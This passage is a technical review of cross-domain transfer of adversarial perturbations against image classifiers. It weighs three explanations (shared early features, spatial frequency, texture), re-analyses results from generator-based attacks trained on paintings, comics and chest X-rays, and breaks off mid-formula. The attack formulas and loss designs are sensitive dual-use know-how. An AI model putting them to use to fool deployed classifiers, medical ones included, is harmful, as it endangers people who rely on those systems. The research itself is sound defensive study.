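# Why adversarial perturbations transfer between image domains: early features, frequency and texture

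## Adversarial perturbations, domains and the three explanations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen so that a classifier (a program that sorts images into classes) gets the image wrong. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described such perturbations in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that a perturbation computed with one network often misled another. Researchers call this transfer. Perturbations can also transfer between image domains. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) misled classifiers of ordinary photographs with perturbations learned from paintings, comics and chest X-rays.

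A network that classifies X-rays and a network that classifies dog breeds have no classes in common, and their images look nothing alike. A perturbation that fools both must exploit something the networks share despite these differences. Researchers usually propose one of three explanations: the networks have similar edge and texture detectors in their early layers, they are sensitive to the same spatial frequencies, or they both rely on texture.

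### The classifier and the attack

A digital image is a grid of numbers from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), or three such grids if it is in colour. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which are built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 or 7 by 7. The network slides each filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter and close to zero where it does not. The sums form a new image, called a feature map, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs.

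Each layer contains many filters, and each filter produces a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so it responds to combinations of patterns across a wider area of the image. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Older networks have eight layers, and some later ones have over a hundred. The early layers are those nearest the pixels, and the late layers are those nearest the scores.

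A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce mistakes on labelled images. This works because the whole network is "a single differentiable score function" (notes for Stanford CS231n, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*), so one can compute how a tiny change in any weight would alter the scores. The same calculation works for pixels, so an attacker can keep the weights fixed and change the image in whichever direction raises the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this in one step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computing the direction once and moving every pixel up or down by the same small amount.

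The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues changed one network's answer on a photograph with a budget of about 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Most experiments on transfer between domains use a budget of 10, about 4% of the range.

An attacker computes perturbations with one network, the surrogate, to mislead another, the target, which is not used in the computation. The attacker can compute a new perturbation for every image, but two other methods take less computation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds a single pattern that misleads a network on most images. Its algorithm goes through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern leaves the prediction unchanged, the algorithm finds the smallest additional change that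 alters the prediction, adds it to the pattern, and reduces the total to fit the budget. The other method is to train a generator, a second network that turns any image into a perturbed one in a single pass. The surrogate's weights stay fixed while the generator is trained until its output reliably raises the surrogate's error. A final clipping step keeps the change to every pixel within the budget.

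Two measures of an attack's success are common and easy to confuse. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. Remaining accuracy is the share of perturbed images that the target model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Moving an already misclassified image to a different wrong class raises the fooling rate without lowering accuracy, so fooling rates tend to make attacks look stronger.

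Neither number means much without a noise baseline, the effect of random noise of the same size. Naseer and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with a budget of 10 changed 23.59% of the predictions of VGG-19, a widely used 19-layer network, though the network still classified 64.65% of the images correctly. In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations with a small network for handwritten digits and passed the perturbed digits to a simple linear classifier, which got 21.1% of them wrong. But that classifier also got 21.2% of the clean training digits wrong, so the perturbations had not transferred. They did transfer modestly to a second small network, which made no errors on the clean training digits or on digits with random noise of nearly twice the size, but misread 6.6% of the perturbed ones.

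### Three kinds of transfer

"Transfer" covers at least three different findings, and evidence for one is often quoted as though it supported another.

In cross-model transfer, the data stay the same and the architecture changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations for six networks, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The perturbation computed with VGG-19 had a fooling rate of 77.8% on VGG-19 itself and between 53.6% and 73.5% on the other five networks. The perturbation computed with GoogLeNet, whose design is quite different, transferred less well. Its fooling rate was 78.9% on GoogLeNet and between 39.2% and 46.2% on the others.

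A perturbation transfers between images if it also fools the surrogate on images that were not used to compute it. The same universal perturbations, computed on 10,000 photographs, fooled their own networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 other photographs. A perturbation computed on only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still had a fooling rate above 30% on GoogLeNet. So a network is vulnerable to changes in the same directions on most of its inputs, though another network may not be vulnerable in those directions.

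A domain is a kind of image together with its classification task, such as chest X-rays or bird species. In cross-domain transfer, the target model comes from another domain, with different images and classes. In the strictest version, which Naseer and colleagues define, the attacker has no access to the target model, its list of classes or its training data.

The ImageNet results do not establish anything of this kind. All six networks had learned to separate the same 1,000 classes, so a perturbation could work by exploiting class boundaries that were similar across all six. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found some evidence of this on GoogLeNet, where most perturbed images ended up in a few dominant classes. A network that classifies birds does not have those classes, so if the perturbation still works on it, it must work in some other way.

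The terminology is unsettled. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a review of attacks and defences, ranks three kinds of transfer from easiest to hardest: to the same architecture trained on different data, to a different architecture trained for the same task, and to a model trained for a different task. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), instead has a category for transfer between different machine-learning techniques, and its example of different tasks is outlining objects and detecting them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the division used here. It distinguishes cross-model, cross-dataset and cross-domain transfer, and rates cross-domain transfer as the hardest.

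### Why a faint pattern can move a filter

The arithmetic of a single filter shows why a chosen pattern does more than noise. The Sobel filter is a classic hand-made edge detector, much older than the networks discussed here:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

It subtracts the brightness on the right of a patch from the brightness on the left, so it responds to vertical edges. With pixel values rescaled to 0–1, the sharpest possible edge gives a response of 4.

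If each pixel can change by up to 10/255, raising every pixel under a positive weight and lowering every pixel under a negative one shifts the response the most. Each change then pushes the sum in the same direction, so the total shift is the per-pixel change times the sum of the absolute weights, 10/255 × 8 ≈ 0.31. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is the per-pixel change times the square root of the sum of squared weights, 10/255 × √12 ≈ 0.14. The aligned pattern therefore shifts the response about 2.3 times as much as typical noise.

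That advantage is small, but it grows with the size of the filter. For n weights of equal size, the aligned shift is proportional to n and the random one to √n, so the ratio is √n. A 7 by 7 filter over three colour grids has 147 weights, which gives a ratio of about 12. For a filter covering a whole image of some 150,000 values, the ratio would be about 390. Goodfellow and colleagues based their account of adversarial perturbations on this argument that very many tiny aligned changes add up to a large one. They also tested whether random noise could replace aligned perturbations in training. Training on perturbed examples cut a digit classifier's error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

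This argument is incomplete, because a perturbation can shift the response without changing the class if the image's score is far from the boundary. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the adding-up explanation for this reason and argues that adversarial examples exist when the class boundary lies close to the data, however many pixels there are. For a linear classifier with weights w and image x, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the exact condition: a small perturbation suffices when |w·x| is much smaller than the length of w. The factor of √n still explains why noise is a weaker attack than a chosen pattern, but it does not by itself explain why networks are so easy to mislead.

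### Frequency and texture

Spatial frequency is how fast brightness varies across an image. Broad shading is low frequency; fine detail is high. A frequency transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, from very slow to very fast, and lists how much of each wave the image contains. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, does this with cosines. For an image f of N by N pixels, the amount of the wave numbered (u, v) is, up to a scaling factor,

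$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} f(x,y)\,\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi u}{N}\left(x+\tfrac12\right)\right]\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi v}{N}\left(y+\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

Larger u means faster variation from left to right, and larger v means faster variation from top to bottom. The Fourier transform works similarly but uses sines as well as cosines, so each wave has both a strength and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Both transforms are reversible, so an experimenter can delete all the fast waves from a perturbation, transform back, and test what is left.

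The Sobel filter has a frequency preference that is easy to work out. Each pattern in the table stays within 10/255 per pixel.

| Pattern added to the image | Shift in the Sobel response |
|---|---|
| Vertical stripes, two pixels bright, two dark | 0.31 at every position, alternating in sign |
| Random plus-or-minus noise | 0.14 (standard deviation) |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel bright, one dark | 0 |
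| One slow wave across a width of 224 pixels | below 0.01 |

The filter responds most strongly to a pattern exactly halfway up the frequency scale. The fastest stripes produce no response because the pixels under the filter's left and right columns are always equal. The slow wave produces only a weak response because it hardly changes over three pixels.

Texture is a repeated local surface pattern, like fur, brickwork or the grain of a scan. Shape is the arrangement of parts and outlines. If you cut a photograph of a cat into small tiles and shuffle them, most of the fur texture remains but the cat's shape is lost. A classifier may use either cue. A common way to find out which is the cue-conflict test, which uses images that combine one object's outline with another's surface. In discussing transfer between domains, Wang and colleagues remark that models often rely too heavily on texture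 and style.

### What was known about early layers

The idea that early layers are interchangeable predates the work on cross-domain attacks. By 2014 researchers had noticed that networks trained on photographs nearly always learned the same two kinds of first-layer filter: blobs of colour and Gabor filters (short sets of parallel stripes that fade out from the centre). Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) remark in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that any other filters made people suspect a software bug.

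To measure how far this generality goes, they divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. They counted the copied layers as "general" if the resulting network performed as well as one trained entirely on B. As a control, they copied layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B, because splitting a network can itself hurt performance.

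Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, layer three lost a little, and layers four to seven lost more. The control showed that most of the loss in the middle of the network came from the cut. In layers six and seven, it came mainly from features specialised to A. The loss was also larger when the halves were less similar. By the last copied layer, it was 8% with random halves and 25% when A held man-made things and B natural ones.

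This experiment became the usual evidence that networks share early features, though it supports a slightly weaker claim. Both halves of the data were ImageNet photographs, and the experiment involved no attacks. It showed that a network trained on B can use early layers learned on A, but not that a network trained on B alone would learn them. An account of transfer between separately trained networks depends on the second claim.

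In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how strongly a network's first layer, taken as a whole, responds to each spatial frequency. Trained networks responded most to intermediate frequencies and little to very low or very high ones. The profiles of two different architectures correlated at 0.80 to 0.92, depending on the dataset. Even networks trained on random labels developed nearly the same profile (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with normal training). Their analysis of a simplified linear network suggests that the profile depends on the statistics of small image patches and on the length and step size of training, not on the classes.

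This supports the expectation that networks trained on X-rays and on birds resemble each other, provided the patches have similar statistics. The datasets in the main comparison are all photographs of objects or faces, so this remains a guess for medical scans.

Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting values and found almost no loss of accuracy in deep networks. Yosinski and colleagues had earlier seen accuracy fall quickly with random filters in the first two layers. The two tests used different networks and datasets, with tiny pictures in ten classes for the 2022 test and full ImageNet for the earlier one, which may explain the disagreement. If the later result holds more widely, the familiar early filters are a by-product of training, and networks can do without them.

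### Three claims that could fail

According to the shared-features explanation, training on almost any images produces nearly the same early filters, so a perturbation that corrupts their output in the surrogate also corrupts it in the target. Every later layer then receives corrupted feature maps, whatever the classes are. If this is right, perturbations aimed at the surrogate's early layers should transfer between domains better than perturbations aimed at its class scores. A target with unrelated early filters, such as one with a frozen random first layer, should be harder to fool than an ordinary one.

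The frequency explanation requires only that networks amplify the same band of frequencies, even if their filters differ. A perturbation with its energy in that band would then do damage wherever its peaks fall in the image. Transfer should therefore survive the removal of everything outside the band and collapse when the band itself is removed. A stricter test keeps the amplitude of every frequency component in a successful perturbation but randomises the phases, which preserves the frequency content and destroys the spatial pattern. If the scrambled version transfers much worse, frequency content cannot fully explain transfer.

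According to the texture explanation, perturbations transfer because networks in many domains classify by surface pattern, and the perturbation lays a false texture over the real one. Two networks with identical early filters could still differ in how much they rely on texture, since later layers can assemble edges into outlines or just count them. If the explanation is right, a target network trained to rely on outlines should lose less accuracy than an otherwise similar one that relies on texture. Accuracy should also fall more in domains whose classes differ in surface, such as fabrics, than in domains whose classes differ in outline, such as road signs. Equal losses in both comparisons would be strong evidence against the explanation.

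The three explanations are hard to separate in an experiment. The two-pixel stripes in the table are the best possible input for an early edge filter, but they also consist of a single spatial frequency and form a repeated local pattern, or texture. An attack with those stripes would therefore confirm all three explanations at once. Learned filters raise the same difficulty. Gabor filters respond to a particular frequency and direction, and *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) recommends them partly because they are good at telling textures apart. Olah and colleagues (2020) catalogued the first five layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* and found both edge detectors and texture detectors there. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in one early layer of the same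 network that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth shading on the other.

A strong attack on early layers is weak evidence for shared features unless the perturbations it is compared with have matching frequency content. Similarly, a strong high-frequency attack is weak evidence about the role of frequency if the filtering also removed every coarse pattern that an early filter could respond to.

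## Generators trained on paintings, comics and chest X-rays

The first evidence of cross-domain transfer came from generators. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, had already trained generators to attack ImageNet networks. Their generator outputs a perturbation, which they scale down if its largest value exceeds the budget and then add to the photograph. The trained generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image in an attack on Inception-v3.

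With a budget of 10, these generators had fooling rates of 80.8% on VGG-16, 84.1% on VGG-19 and 98.3% on Inception-v3 when each was tested on the model it was trained against. To test transfer between models, still within ImageNet, Poursaeed and colleagues used universal patterns and limited their overall size instead of the change per pixel. A pattern computed with VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 89.6% of images and ResNet-152, a much deeper network of a different design, on 52.2%. A pattern computed with ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on only 31.9%.

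### The projection and the relativistic loss

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues kept this arrangement but changed two parts of it. Their generator G outputs a complete image instead of a perturbation. A projection step then pulls each pixel back to within the budget ε of the original image x:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\varepsilon,\ \max(G(x),\,x-\varepsilon))\big)$$

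The outer clip keeps the values in the valid range for an image. With a budget of 10, a pixel that the generator brightened by 60 levels ends up only 10 levels brighter than the original, and so does one that it brightened by 12. Scaling down the whole pattern would have kept the first change larger than the second. Clipping therefore pushes many more pixels to the limit, and two attacks with the same budget can change an image by different amounts overall. The raw outputs that Naseer and colleagues show look like repainted photographs, so their final perturbations probably consist largely of changes of exactly plus or minus 10.

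The other change is to the loss, the number that training pushes up or down. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct class. It depends only on the perturbed image. The relativistic version also uses the surrogate's response to the clean image. If the surrogate gives class k the score a_k on the clean image and a′_k on the perturbed one, and y is the class to be destroyed, the relativistic loss is

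$$\mathrm{RCE}=-\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

The generator learns to maximize this, which means lowering the score of y relative to the changes in the other scores. Paintings have no ImageNet labels, but the surrogate's own prediction on the clean painting can serve as y. Naseer and colleagues argue that comparing the two responses gives the generator a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the kind of image.

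They also argue that the relativistic loss produces larger gradients, and a small example shows when this is true. The derivative of the plain loss with respect to a′_y is p − 1, where p is the probability of y on the perturbed image. For the relativistic loss it is r − 1, where r is the fraction inside the logarithm. Suppose a surrogate with 1,000 classes gives y a probability of 0.99 and the perturbation is still zero. The plain derivative is then −0.01. All the score differences are zero, so r is 1/1,000 and the relativistic derivative is −0.999, about a hundred times larger. Once p is close to zero, both derivatives are close to −1 and the advantage disappears.

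This is a good reason to expect faster training, but the argument does not involve the target. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, though a reviewer objected that it did not explain why the loss helps. With paintings as training images and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the relativistic loss raised fooling rates on four other ImageNet networks by a moderate 7 to 9 points, for instance from 78.96% to 85.88% on VGG-19. The plain loss already reached 66% to 79%, so most of the transfer did not depend on the relativistic loss.

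### Foreign images, familiar surrogate

The paper's best-known result is a fooling rate of about 99% on ImageNet photographs, from generators that had never seen one. The surrogates in that experiment were ImageNet networks. These are the fooling rates in per cent at a budget of 10:

| Surrogate | Generator's training images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Paintings | 99.58 | 98.97 | 47.90 |
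| VGG-16 | Comics | 99.83 | 99.56 | 58.18 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.75 | 99.44 | 52.64 |
| ResNet-152 | Paintings | 86.95 | 85.88 | 98.03 |
| ResNet-152 | Comics | 88.94 | 88.84 | 94.18 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 95.40 | 93.26 | 99.02 |

Here, replacing ImageNet photographs with paintings or comics lowers the attack's success rate by at most 8 or 9 points, and comics do slightly better than photographs when VGG-16 is the surrogate. Moving from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 lowers the rate by more than 40 points, whatever the training images were. The 99% rate on a network other than the surrogate is for transfer between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design.

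This is therefore cross-model transfer with unusual training images, because the surrogate's scores could still give the generator information about the target's classes. The result shows that an attacker with a suitable surrogate hardly needs images from the target's domain. It does little to explain why a network trained on X-rays and one trained on photographs would share a weakness.

Later descriptions tend to keep the looser meaning of "cross-domain". Wang and colleagues summarise the method as training in a source domain of paintings or cartoons and attacking in a target domain such as ImageNet, without mentioning what the surrogate was trained on. The original paper's abstract lists medical images with paintings and cartoons just before it gives the 99% figure, but the paper's tables pair X-ray images only with an X-ray surrogate. *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability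 of Adversarial Perturbations"* (Naseer, 2019) offers trained generators for four surrogates, all ImageNet networks. Using these generators to attack an ImageNet classifier repeats the easier experiment, in which the surrogate and target share a training domain.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) call a similar arrangement "data leakage" in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*. Their criticism concerns targeted attacks, which try to force one particular wrong class, and includes the targeted version of Naseer and colleagues' method. In their own tests, the surrogate and generator were both trained on ImageNet, and the targets were classifiers of birds, aircraft, cars and other subjects. With 200 bird species, two earlier targeted methods produced the chosen species between 0.45% and 1.55% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. The new method reached 6% to 13% at a budget of 16. Forcing a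 chosen class is much harder than causing any error, so these low rates do not carry over to untargeted attacks. They do show how much an attack can depend on a surrogate trained on the target's classes.

### A chest X-ray network as surrogate

Naseer and colleagues also ran the harder experiment, in which the surrogate was ChexNet, a 121-layer DenseNet trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the targets were three ImageNet networks. They trained one generator on X-rays, one on paintings and one on comics, and tested all three on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. ChexNet's training started from ImageNet weights, so it is more closely related to the targets than it seems, but it no longer predicted ImageNet classes.

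The table gives the results at a budget of 10. The excess is the fooling rate minus that of Gaussian noise. The last column gives an estimate of the noise budget that would fool the target equally often, interpolated from the paper's noise results at budgets of 10, 16 and 32.

| Training images | Target | Fooling rate (%) | Noise (%) | Excess (points) | Equivalent noise budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
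| X-rays | VGG-19 | 40.81 | 23.59 | 17.22 | 20 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50 | 22.00 | 18.06 | 3.94 | 13 |
| X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 20.53 | 17.05 | 3.48 | 13 |
| Paintings | VGG-19 | 47.12 | 23.59 | 23.53 | 24 |
| Paintings | ResNet-50 | 31.52 | 18.06 | 13.46 | 20 |
| Paintings | DenseNet-121 | 29.00 | 17.05 | 11.95 | 21 |
| Comics | VGG-19 | 48.47 | 23.59 | 24.88 | 25 |
| Comics | ResNet-50 | 33.69 | 18.06 | 15.63 | 22 |
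| Comics | DenseNet-121 | 31.81 | 17.05 | 14.76 | 24 |

The rates fell from 99% to between 20% and 48%, and noise accounts for much of what remains. When both the images and the surrogate came from the X-ray domain, the attack on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 was barely stronger than noise. ResNet-50 classified 67.72% of the photographs correctly under the attack, compared with 70.74% under noise.

Even that small excess may not come from the pattern. The paper does not give the standard deviation of its noise. If it was equal to the budget of 10 and the noise was then clipped, the root-mean-square change per pixel would be about 7.2, compared with 10 for a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full budget. To reach 10, the noise would need a budget of about 14, and the X-ray perturbations did no more to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 than noise with a budget of 13. A better control would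 keep the size of every pixel's change and shuffle the positions or flip the signs at random.

The other results are too large to dismiss this way. Perturbations from the comics generator fool each of the three targets about as often as noise with a budget of 22 to 25, so their effect is more uniform than the raw fooling rates suggest. VGG-19 looks most vulnerable to them largely because it is also the most sensitive to noise. Noise sensitivity explains less of the X-ray generator's results, since its perturbations match noise with a budget of 20 on VGG-19 and only 13 on the other two.

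DenseNet-121 has the same architecture as ChexNet, yet it was the hardest of the three targets to fool in every row. A shared architecture was not enough to make the perturbations transfer more easily from the surrogate.

### Larger budgets

A larger perturbation budget raises the fooling rate of noise as well as that of the attack. The next table gives the attack's fooling rate minus that of noise, in percentage points, along with the rate for noise alone.

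| Target | Measure | Budget 10 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Noise alone (%) | 23.6 | 33.8 | 61.1 |
| VGG-19 | X-ray excess | 17.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| VGG-19 | Comics excess | 24.9 | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Noise alone (%) | 18.1 | 25.8 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-50 | X-ray excess | 3.9 | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Comics excess | 15.6 | 26.0 | 24.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | Noise alone (%) | 17.1 | 23.3 | 39.9 |
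| DenseNet-121 | X-ray excess | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Comics excess | 14.8 | 27.1 | 32.0 |

At a budget of 16, every excess over noise is larger, and the X-ray generator's small lead on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 roughly doubles. This makes it less likely that clipping explains the whole effect. On ResNet-50, the X-ray perturbations at 16 are as effective as noise with a budget of about 22.5. That is slightly more than a difference in typical pixel change would produce, under the same assumption about the noise.

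At a budget of 32, the excess over noise on VGG-19 stops growing because the X-ray perturbations already fool the network on 88% of the photographs, which leaves little room for improvement. Noise fools it on 61%. The X-ray generator also catches up with the comics generator at this budget, after trailing it by almost 8 points at a budget of 10. When fooling rates are close to the maximum, they can hide a difference between two attacks, so smaller budgets better show which one transfers better.

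In their conclusion, Naseer and colleagues cite success rates of about 88% for generators trained on X-rays and about 72% for those trained on comics. They obtained these rates with a perturbation budget of 32, which allows changes of up to an eighth of the brightness range. They don't mention the budget or the noise baseline in the conclusion.

### Why comics worked better than X-rays

In the ChexNet experiment, the surrogate and the targets stayed the same, and only the generator's training images changed. On ResNet-50, the excess over noise was four times as large with comics as with X-rays. This is surprising because ChexNet was trained on X-rays, and its pneumonia predictions for comics are meaningless.

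So the generator needed only images on which the surrogate's scores could change, whether or not those scores gave sensible predictions. This counts against the idea that the perturbation erases evidence for a meaningful class, and fits the idea that it disturbs more general processing. A plausible reason comics worked better than X-rays is that a generator trained on X-rays can raise ChexNet's error by interfering with features specific to lungs and ribs, which doesn't help against a classifier of photographs. A generator trained on comics can't rely on those features. Nobody tested this explanation directly in the 2019 work, and at least two more mundane ones remain possible.

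The amount of training may partly explain why the generators performed differently. The datasets contained about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics and 10,000 X-rays, and each generator passed over its own dataset ten times. The X-ray generator was therefore trained on 100,000 images, counting repeats, and the comics generator on 500,000. In a separate experiment, Naseer and colleagues found that transfer to ordinary networks improved as training went on, and they expected further gains beyond ten passes. The amount of training cannot fully explain the results, because paintings were the largest dataset and did slightly worse than comics. An experiment with 10,000 images of each kind and equally long training would have controlled for this difference and been easy to run.

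The other explanation is that the generator is itself a network working outside its training domain. The paper describes its attack as independent of the individual image, but another of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the generator still computes a separate perturbation for each one, so at test time it has to process a colour photograph. Comics contain colour, sharp outlines and varied scenes, while the X-rays show only grey chests in much the same position. A generator trained on X-rays may therefore do badly on photographs even if ChexNet and ResNet-50 share many weaknesses. One could test this by optimising a single universal pattern against ChexNet on each set of images, since a fixed pattern does not depend on the photograph it is added to.

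### Do X-rays count against the texture explanation?

Naseer and colleagues remark that chest X-rays do not have much texture, "an important feature to deceive ImageNet models", yet perturbations learned against ChexNet did much better than noise. This result could be used to argue against the texture explanation, on the grounds that a generator trained on smooth images has no textures to learn, so its success must come from something else.

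The argument fails because a perturbation need not have the same texture as the images the generator was trained on. The generator is trained to raise the surrogate's error, and the loss doesn't reward it for copying the texture of its training images. It can add a fine repeated pattern to a smooth image of a lung if that pattern changes ChexNet's scores. In an experiment with paintings, the perturbations developed from smooth shapes into "locally strong patterns" during training, and transfer to ordinary networks rose at the same time. Smoothing the patterns made them less effective against those networks.

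The numbers do not support the objection either. The X-ray generator can fairly be called "much better than noise" on VGG-19, but it beat noise by only 4 points on the other two targets. The generators trained on paintings and comics, which the authors say should offer more texture, beat noise by three to four times as much on those two targets. This is only weak support for the texture explanation, because the training sets also differed in size, colour and variety.

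It is also unclear whether X-rays lack texture. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the vulnerability of medical classifiers to "complex biological textures". A multi-step attack computed on their chest X-ray classifier cut its accuracy from 93.99% to 0.56% with a budget of 0.3, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Their evidence for texture comes from saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change most affects the network's error. The sensitive regions were larger in some medical images than in photographs, but a region can be sensitive without being textured. Ma and colleagues also give more weight to another cause, the use of very large networks for simple diagnostic tasks.

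Neither group measured texture. One way would be to cut X-rays into tiles, shuffle them and see how well a network could still learn the diagnosis. That would at least show whether local patterns are enough for the task. This matters more to the texture explanation than how smooth an X-ray looks to a person.

The easier experiment offers a better clue in favour of texture. Naseer and colleagues show five photographs, including a bee-eater, an impala and a crane, perturbed by a generator trained on paintings against Inception-v3. The network classified all five as jigsaw puzzles. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the paintings were biased towards that class, but the bias may well lie in the network. Poursaeed and colleagues, who used no paintings, could make the same network classify photographs as jigsaw puzzles 98.1% of the time, compared with 87.4% for hamsters. A jigsaw puzzle can show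 any scene and is identified by its repeated pattern of interlocking edges, so it is a natural class for an image with a false texture laid over it. However, five images from one surrogate are only a hint, and ChexNet has no jigsaw class.

### Networks trained on disjoint halves of ImageNet

ChexNet started from ImageNet weights, so any weaknesses it shares with the targets may be inherited. A test in the paper's supplement avoids this problem by using networks that share neither classes nor inherited weights. Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500 and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each set. They then used the 25,000 validation images of each half to measure how well attacks transferred to classes the surrogate had never learned.

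The attacks transferred, and they transferred better with the relativistic loss than with the plain one. They compute a new perturbation for each image, so the result also shows that transfer does not require a generator. The design resembles the split that Yosinski and colleagues used to study early layers, but without copying layers from one network to the other.

The test is less useful than it could have been for explaining why the attack transfers. It was designed to compare two losses, so it has no noise baseline to show how much of the damage came from the chosen pattern. The halves may also have been quite similar. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, and unless all of them fall on one side, both networks learn to tell dogs apart by their coats. The main problem is that both halves consist of photographs with the same range of edges, frequencies and surfaces, so all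 three explanations predict that the attack will transfer.

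## Disrupting ImageNet features at different depths

If the shared-features explanation is right, attacks on early layers should transfer between domains better than attacks on class scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this most directly in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. They reversed the X-ray experiment by training both the surrogate and the generator on ImageNet, then attacking classifiers for seven other datasets.

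Four of the datasets are coarse-grained, meaning their classes are easy to tell apart. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain small photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. The other three are fine-grained and cover 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 kinds of aircraft. Zhang and colleagues attacked one network for each coarse-grained dataset and three for each fine-grained one.

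### A loss without classes

The generator's architecture, the clipping step and the budget of 10 are the same as in Naseer and colleagues' attack. What differs is the loss. Let f_L(x) be all the feature maps at a chosen layer L for the clean image x, written out as one long list of numbers, and let f_L(x′) be the list for the perturbed image. Training adjusts the generator's weights θ to minimize the cosine similarity of the two lists:

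$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{f_L(x')\cdot f_L(x)}{\|f_L(x')\|\,\|f_L(x)\|}$$

If the clean features are (3, 4), a perturbation that doubles them to (6, 8) leaves the cosine similarity at 1, while one that changes them to (5, 0) lowers it to 0.6, although both move the features by about the same distance. The generator therefore has to change the mix of patterns that the layer detects, because strengthening them all by the same factor doesn't lower the similarity. The loss doesn't use class scores, so the generator gets no direct information about the boundaries between ImageNet classes.

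For VGG-16 and VGG-19, Zhang and colleagues attacked the third of five pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps. For ResNet-152 they attacked the last block of the second of four stages, and for DenseNet-169 the second of four dense blocks. By each of these points, the network has reduced a photograph 224 pixels wide to a grid of 28 by 28 cells. The paper calls these features "low-level", but seven of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers come before this point, so "middle" is a better description.

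### Random normalization and domain-agnostic attention

Zhang and colleagues also proposed two additions, each meant to correct a difference between ImageNet and the unseen domains. Random normalization deals with brightness and contrast. Pixel values in ImageNet, for instance, have about twice the standard deviation of those in SVHN, so a generator trained only on ImageNet may depend on its typical contrast. During training, the clean and perturbed images both pass through

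$$\mathrm{RN}(x)=\sigma\cdot\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'}+\mu$$

before they reach the surrogate. Here μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation, and μ′ and σ′ are random draws centred on 0.50 and 0.75. If the surrogate then normalizes its input as usual, by subtracting μ and dividing by σ, the result is simply (x − μ′)/σ′. Since ImageNet's σ is about 0.23, the surrogate typically receives an image with less than a third of its normal contrast, and the perturbation shrinks by the same factor. The generator has to find patterns that still work under these conditions.

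Ordinary data augmentation could not replace random normalization. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the basic attack left the fine-grained targets with 58.71% accuracy. Random normalization strengthened the attack, leaving 47.78%, but random cropping, flipping and colour changes during training weakened it, leaving 62.29%.

Domain-agnostic attention corrects for feature maps that respond to the wrong part of an unfamiliar image, such as the background behind a bird. It averages the C feature maps at layer L into a single map,

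$$A_L=\frac{1}{C}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{C}[f_L(x)]_i\right|,$$

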